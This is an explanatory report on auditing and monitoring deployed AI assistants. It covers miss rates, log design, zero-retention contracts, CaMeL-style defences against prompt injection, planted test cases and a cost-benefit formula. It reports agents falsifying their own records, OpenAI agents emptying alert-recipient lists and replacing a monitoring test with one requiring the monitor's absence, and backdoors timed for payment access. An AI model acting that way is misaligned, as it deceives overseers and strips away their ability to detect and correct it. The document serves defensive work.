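Operators often start a new assistant with limited access and extend it if nothing goes wrong. Extending access can seem safe when the auditor raises no alarms, but how strongly that supports the decision depends on the auditor's miss rate.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will manipulate a new office assistant during a three-month trial. The auditor would miss such manipulation 40% of the time. If it raises no alert during the trial, the absence of an alert multiplies the odds of manipulation by the miss rate. The odds fall from 1:9 to 0.4:9, which is a probability of 4.3%.

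The operator then lets the assistant make payments, which raises the possible loss from £10,000 to £100,000. If the 4.3% is also a fair estimate of the risk over the next three months, the expected loss rises from £1,000 to about £4,300. After three months without an alarm, the operator could have slightly more than doubled the amount at risk without raising the expected loss, but multiplied it by ten.

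Even this is optimistic, because the auditor may miss a skilled attacker's manipulation much more often than its supplier measured. If it missed 90% of such cases, the absence of an alarm would reduce the probability of manipulation only from 10% to 9.1%. An attacker who has planted a backdoor may also wait to use it until the assistant can make payments, in which case a trial without alarms provides no reassurance.

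People who have seen no alerts for months may become complacent and stop looking for manipulation in other ways. They are then even less likely to learn that the auditor missed something.

### Keeping conversations in order to review them

A classifier can score a message as it passes and then delete it, but an auditor that looks for attacks spread over several days needs a record of the earlier days. This gives developers a good reason to keep conversations.

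The Hugging Face investigation supports their case. The investigators first worked with about 285 selected transcripts. On their last visit they received a broader set of 1,196, which Greenblatt says greatly changed their understanding of the events. They learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. If OpenAI had deleted the transcripts after each task, nobody could have found this out. Records can also help an honest user contest a wrongful block.

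Stored conversations can contain sensitive information. Rao and colleagues give the example of what people tell language models in therapy apps. Removing names may not be enough to protect users, because the time and details of their activity can identify them. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, which makes it harder to bring in outside investigators.

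Some business customers have a contract for zero data retention, under which the supplier doesn't store their prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic lists Opus 5 as compatible with zero data retention. Under such a contract, the supplier can still screen each exchange as it happens, but can't review it later. The customer could store the conversations itself, but would then have to review and protect them.

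A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. For several months in 2025, a US court required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers.

Stored conversations are an attractive target because they may contain personal details, business secrets, and passwords or login tokens like those in LiteLLM's logs. Sending them to an outside auditor creates another copy to protect. Hugging Face ran its analysis on its own machines, so neither the attackers' data nor the credentials referenced in it left the company.

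In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed a leak at Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for business customers. An attacker had broken into Mixpanel and copied data that included customers' names, e-mail addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers that criminals might use the data to write convincing fraudulent messages. The damage was limited because Mixpanel had never received customers' conversations, but a supplier that reviews transcripts has to receive them.

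Nearly everything in such a store comes from people who did nothing wrong. If the imaginary service with 10 million exchanges a day kept them all for 30 days, it would hold 300 million exchanges, of which 3,000 were attacks. Keeping only the exchanges its auditor flagged would reduce the store to about 300,000, but it would also delete the 150 attacks the auditor missed, which an investigator would most need to see.

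## Designing an auditor whose own failure does little harm

Every auditor will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker may hijack it or switch it off. The damage depends largely on what the operator has connected to the auditor and what the surrounding software does when it receives no verdict. The operator can also set limits that stop some attacks without detecting them, which leaves fewer for the auditor to catch.

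### An auditor without keys

An auditor that only judges text needs no keys like the one on CodeRabbit's server. The operator's software can send a copy of the text to an isolated machine, which returns a verdict and needs no other connection.

The auditor's verdict should have a fixed form, such as "pass", "block" or "ask a person", plus one reason code from a list of 20. That makes 60 possible answers, so each carries less than 6 bits of information. An attacker who hijacked the auditor could still get a wrong verdict, but couldn't use the auditor to send a hostile instruction to the next program. Leaking a password of 16 random letters and digits would take at least 17 answers, and the attacker would need some way to read them. The operator's software should treat anything outside the 60 answers as no verdict, so that malware can't pass as clean by making the auditor refuse to reply.

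A reason code explains very little, so the auditor can also write an explanation for staff, as long as the operator keeps that text away from any model with tools.

An auditing agent can't follow this rule completely, because it needs tools to investigate. But it can work on copies of the records, with read-only access that expires when the investigation ends. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) recommends giving agents only the access their task requires and using each machine for a single job where possible. The agencies meant this for agents in training and testing, but the same limits suit an auditing agent.

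### What a usable log contains

Staff can correct an auditor's mistake only if they can find out what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five questions that people must be able to answer from the record of an agent's work.

| Question | What the log needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Each tool call with its full arguments, result and time | The log shows that the agent queried a database but not what it asked for |
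| In what context? | Blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handovers | An e-mail that the agent reworded to get past a rule looks like any other |
| Did it break a rule? | Every field the rule depends on | Nobody can tell whether a payment had the required approval |
| Who was responsible? | The chain from user to agent to tool to outside service | The log names the agent that fetched the data but not the one that ordered it |
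| Is the record genuine? | Protection against later changes | An intruder can remove the evidence |

On the third question, Nian and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from a log whether an agent followed a rule if no relevant entry contains a field the rule depends on, however many events the log holds. An operator should therefore write the rules before choosing which fields to log.

They also rank protection against changes on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the software adds entries but never deletes or reorders them. At level 2, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing entry 500 breaks its link with entry 501. An intruder who controlled the whole log could still recalculate every later hash. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which an outsider can check, but they help only if the agent can't reach the signing key.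 The safest arrangement is a separate machine that accepts new entries from the agent's software but doesn't let it change old ones.

A signature proves that nobody has changed an entry since it was signed, but not that the entry was true, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own records. The security executive writing in TechRadar therefore advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on the log of the system that received the request. If an assistant reports that it sent an invoice to the accounts department, the mail server's log shows the address it actually went to. This also helps a company whose supplier hosts the agent and holds the transcripts, because the company still has its own mail and login records.

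Companies also have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents that come to light months later. The same article cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of either incident left to investigate. Companies could limit the loss of privacy by deleting message text early and keeping only tool calls and addresses for longer.

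RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* describes monitoring as a way to detect misuse and near misses and names more than a dozen commercial products, but doesn't list the fields a log should have. A buyer could ask the sellers of those products the five questions.

Reconstructing events without a log works poorly. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so an investigator can later work out which agent wrote what. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in the main tests. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%.

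### Auditors of different origin

An auditor from the same model family as the agent it reviews is likely to make some of the same mistakes. According to National Law Review, the October practices advise investigators to have people verify key facts and to cross-check findings with models from another family.

Using a second supplier also helps if someone poisons one auditor, because the other can still report correctly. But it gives attackers another program to target. If each auditor independently has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is almost 4%. Two auditors that both hold passwords could therefore leave the operator worse off than one that holds none.

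### Planted test cases

When an auditor has raised no alerts, the operator can check that it still works by planting harmless copies of attacks in live traffic. For example, an e-mail could contain a hidden instruction to forward an invoice to an address the security team owns.

A test of the auditor has to check that its alerts reach a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes the two incidents in which OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring. In one, an agent emptied the lists of people who receive alerts. The monitor kept recording findings, so a test that checked only its verdicts would have passed. In the other, agents removed the monitor during a software change and replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. Tests of the auditor should therefore be kept where the monitored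 agents can't edit them.

Planted cases can also reveal a gap in monitoring too small to affect the number of alerts. If monitoring is off for 1% of the work, 300 cases spread at random across all the work have a 95% chance of reaching the unmonitored part at least once. These cases should be easy enough that a working auditor always catches them, because otherwise an ordinary miss would look like a gap. Testers can use a separate set of harder cases to track the detection rate, but only for attacks they already know.

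The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that only someone misbehaving would touch, such as a fake password in a folder the agent has no reason to open. Honest work almost never involves using the password, so nearly every alert is real even when attacks are very rare, but a canary can't detect attackers who don't touch it.

### When no verdict arrives

An operator who makes the whole system fail open or fail closed has to accept either unchecked payments or a complete outage. It is better to choose separately for each kind of action. For an office assistant, the choices might look like this:

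| Action | If the auditor gives no verdict |
|---|---|
| Answering a question about company holidays | Continue, and review the exchange later |
| Sending a file outside the company | Hold the message until the auditor is working again |
| Making a payment or deleting records | Stop and ask a person |
| Changing the auditor's own settings | Refuse |

In the imaginary service, the auditor's downtime left 10,000 exchanges a day without a verdict. If 2% of them involve the last three kinds of action, the service has to delay only 200 a day. An attacker who deliberately makes the auditor fail gets unchecked answers but no unchecked payments. Sorting the actions takes some care, because even loading a web page can send data out of the company.

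Nian and colleagues describe a gate of this sort, called Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, with a negligible median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But with only 48 attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%, and some of the researchers reporting the result built the gate. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% would interrupt about 21% of harmless tasks that involve twenty calls, so an operator would do better to use such a gate only for the riskier calls.

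### A person for what can't be undone

A person should approve any irreversible action before it happens, but people who are asked too often stop checking carefully. Suppose an assistant makes 40 payments a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. An employee who approves each payment will see a fraud about once every 250 working days, and by then will probably be clicking "approve" out of habit. If the software requests approval only for new payees and unusually large sums, the employee has fewer requests to read, and a larger share of them deserve attention.

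The confirmation should show the account and amount that the payment system received, because a manipulated agent could describe a payment to a stranger as a routine bill.

A delay can make some irreversible actions reversible. If the software holds outgoing payments for an hour, a transcript reviewer that needs 15 minutes can still stop a bad one, and nobody has to approve the good ones by hand.

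### Limits that need no detection

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. If an office assistant can reply only to people already in a conversation, a hidden instruction can't make it forward an invoice to a stranger, however cleverly the instruction is worded. But the assistant also can't forward an invoice to a new accountant when the employee wants it to. A TechRadar article recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential, which staff can cancel without affecting other agents.

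CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) lets an agent read hostile text without letting that text determine its actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a design based on it, explains how the parts fit together. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send a supplier's latest invoice to the finance director.

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the e-mail, takes out the invoice, looks up the director's address and sends the message.
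2. When the program needs information from the e-mail, a separate model without tools reads the text and returns a value, such as the invoice number.
3. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a written policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

The planning model never reads the e-mail, so an instruction hidden in it can't add a step. An older design by Willison (2023) had only this protection, so an attacker could still change a value that the program used, such as the recipient's address. The labels are meant to prevent this, since a policy can use them to block sending an invoice to any address that came from an e-mail.

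Published accounts disagree about how much this reduces usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was run again, its policies blocked every attack and its usefulness collapsed. With the policies switched off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against one model, so most of the protection in that category came from the policies.

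*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another design, DRIFT, with five models. Across both designs, attacks succeeded 0% to 6.4% of the time, and the agents completed 26% to 67% of harmless tasks. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, completed 63% of harmless tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 50% of the time in one set of tests and 35% in another. The protection is therefore strong, but the loss of usefulness varies widely. All five models were small or old by late 2026, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

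*The LLMbda Calculus* also introduces its own design, RANDORI, and reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness. If independent testers confirmed this result, it would settle whether a design can be that secure without becoming less useful.

One kind of attack remains even then. If an employee asks the assistant to pay the bill in an attached file, the file is supposed to determine who gets the money, and rules based on where information came from can't distinguish a forged bill from a real one. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently built systems all had trouble with such cases, and concludes that they are a limit of the whole approach. In these cases, the operator still needs a person to confirm the payment or an auditor that can recognise a suspicious bill.

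AgentWatcher, the detector described earlier, made the agent fail very few harmless tasks on AgentDojo, far fewer than CaMeL seems to. But an adaptive attacker can keep looking for wording that a detector misses, whereas rewording an instruction doesn't help if the planning model never receives it. Fixed limits are therefore better for the few actions that could do serious damage, and detection is better for the rest.

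### A test of net benefit

An auditor is worth installing if the losses it prevents exceed the costs it adds. Over a year, its net benefit is

A·d·L − (N·f·c + h·H + R),

where

- A is the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed, d the share of them that the auditor stops, and L the average loss from each;
- N is the number of harmless exchanges, f the false-alarm rate, and c the cost of one false alarm;
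- h is the chance that someone compromises the auditor itself, and H the cost if that happens;
- R is the running cost.

In a hypothetical case, 100 attacks a year would succeed without an auditor, and each would cost $20,000. The auditor stops 60% of them, which saves $1.2 million. It also checks 50 million harmless exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of them, at $10 each, which costs $250,000. A 2% chance of a $5 million compromise adds an expected cost of $100,000, and running the auditor costs $300,000. The net benefit is $550,000.

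The auditor breaks even when d is 32.5%. If adaptive attackers cut d to 20%, it loses $250,000 a year. Changes to other inputs can matter just as much:

| Change to the invented case | Net benefit | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$550,000 | 32.5% |
| Adaptive attackers cut d to 20% | −$250,000 | 32.5% |
| The false-alarm rate doubles to 0.1% | +$300,000 | 45% |
| The auditor holds no credentials, so H is $500,000 | +$640,000 | 28% |
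| Fixed limits halve the number of successful attacks | −$50,000 | 65% |

The last row is a reason to set the fixed limits first and then ask whether an auditor is still worth its cost. But if the limits blocked just 1% of the harmless exchanges, at a cost of $10 each, they would cost $5 million, more than twice the total loss from attacks. Strict limits are therefore worthwhile only where an attack could be expensive.

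An operator will know N, f and R fairly well after a month's trial, but will have to guess A and L. The break-even value helps by reducing the decision to whether d exceeds it, which testers can try to find out. A supplier's detection rate is the wrong figure to use for d. The detector in the BrowseSafe++ tests blocked nearly all the original injections but prevented only about a tenth of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, far below the break-even value in the invented case. An operator who allows attackers fewer attempts than those testers did should get a higher d.

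Averages can also be misleading. Suppose 99 of the 100 attacks cost $5,000 each and one costs $1,505,000, so the average is still $20,000. An auditor that stops 60 of the cheap attacks and misses the expensive one has a detection rate of 60%, but it saves only $300,000 and leaves the operator $350,000 worse off overall. A company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss should also treat a 2% chance of it as worse than a guaranteed loss of $100,000, even though the average loss is the same.

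The formula leaves out overtrust. If staff trust the auditor enough to drop a manual check that used to stop 20 other attacks a year, those attacks now reach the auditor. If it detects 60% of them (d = 60%), the other eight succeed and cost another $160,000 a year.

### Who checks the auditor

None of the practices described here requires an outsider to approve an auditor. The ten US practices of 16 October 2026 are also voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

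The agencies advise operators to keep agents away from monitoring software and logs, to attack their own monitors in tests, and to assume that text from a monitored model may be aimed at the monitor. Operators should also work with independent outside auditors. After an incident, they should confirm that the monitors work before restarting any agents, and could replay the incident to check whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect these practices to become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, so ignoring them may be costly even though no law requires them.

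The practices have a gap for companies that only use agents. The layers they recommend monitoring don't include the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts, according to a TechRadar article. Guidance that the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released in spring 2026 covers deployed agents more directly. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it recommends introducing agents gradually, monitoring them closely and keeping people in charge. This guidance is also advice rather than law. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its guidance on incident response for AI and may also revise its guidance on logs.

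Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work its agents do, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The value of OpenAI's plan will depend on who judges the arguments. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week review.

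monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose making such reviews more systematic. Evaluators would work inside the developer's company and test six specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. These claims concern agents that misbehave on their own, but a buyer could ask for the same evidence about manipulation. A buyer can also make a voluntary practice binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract, for example a yearly test by outsiders who may publish their results.
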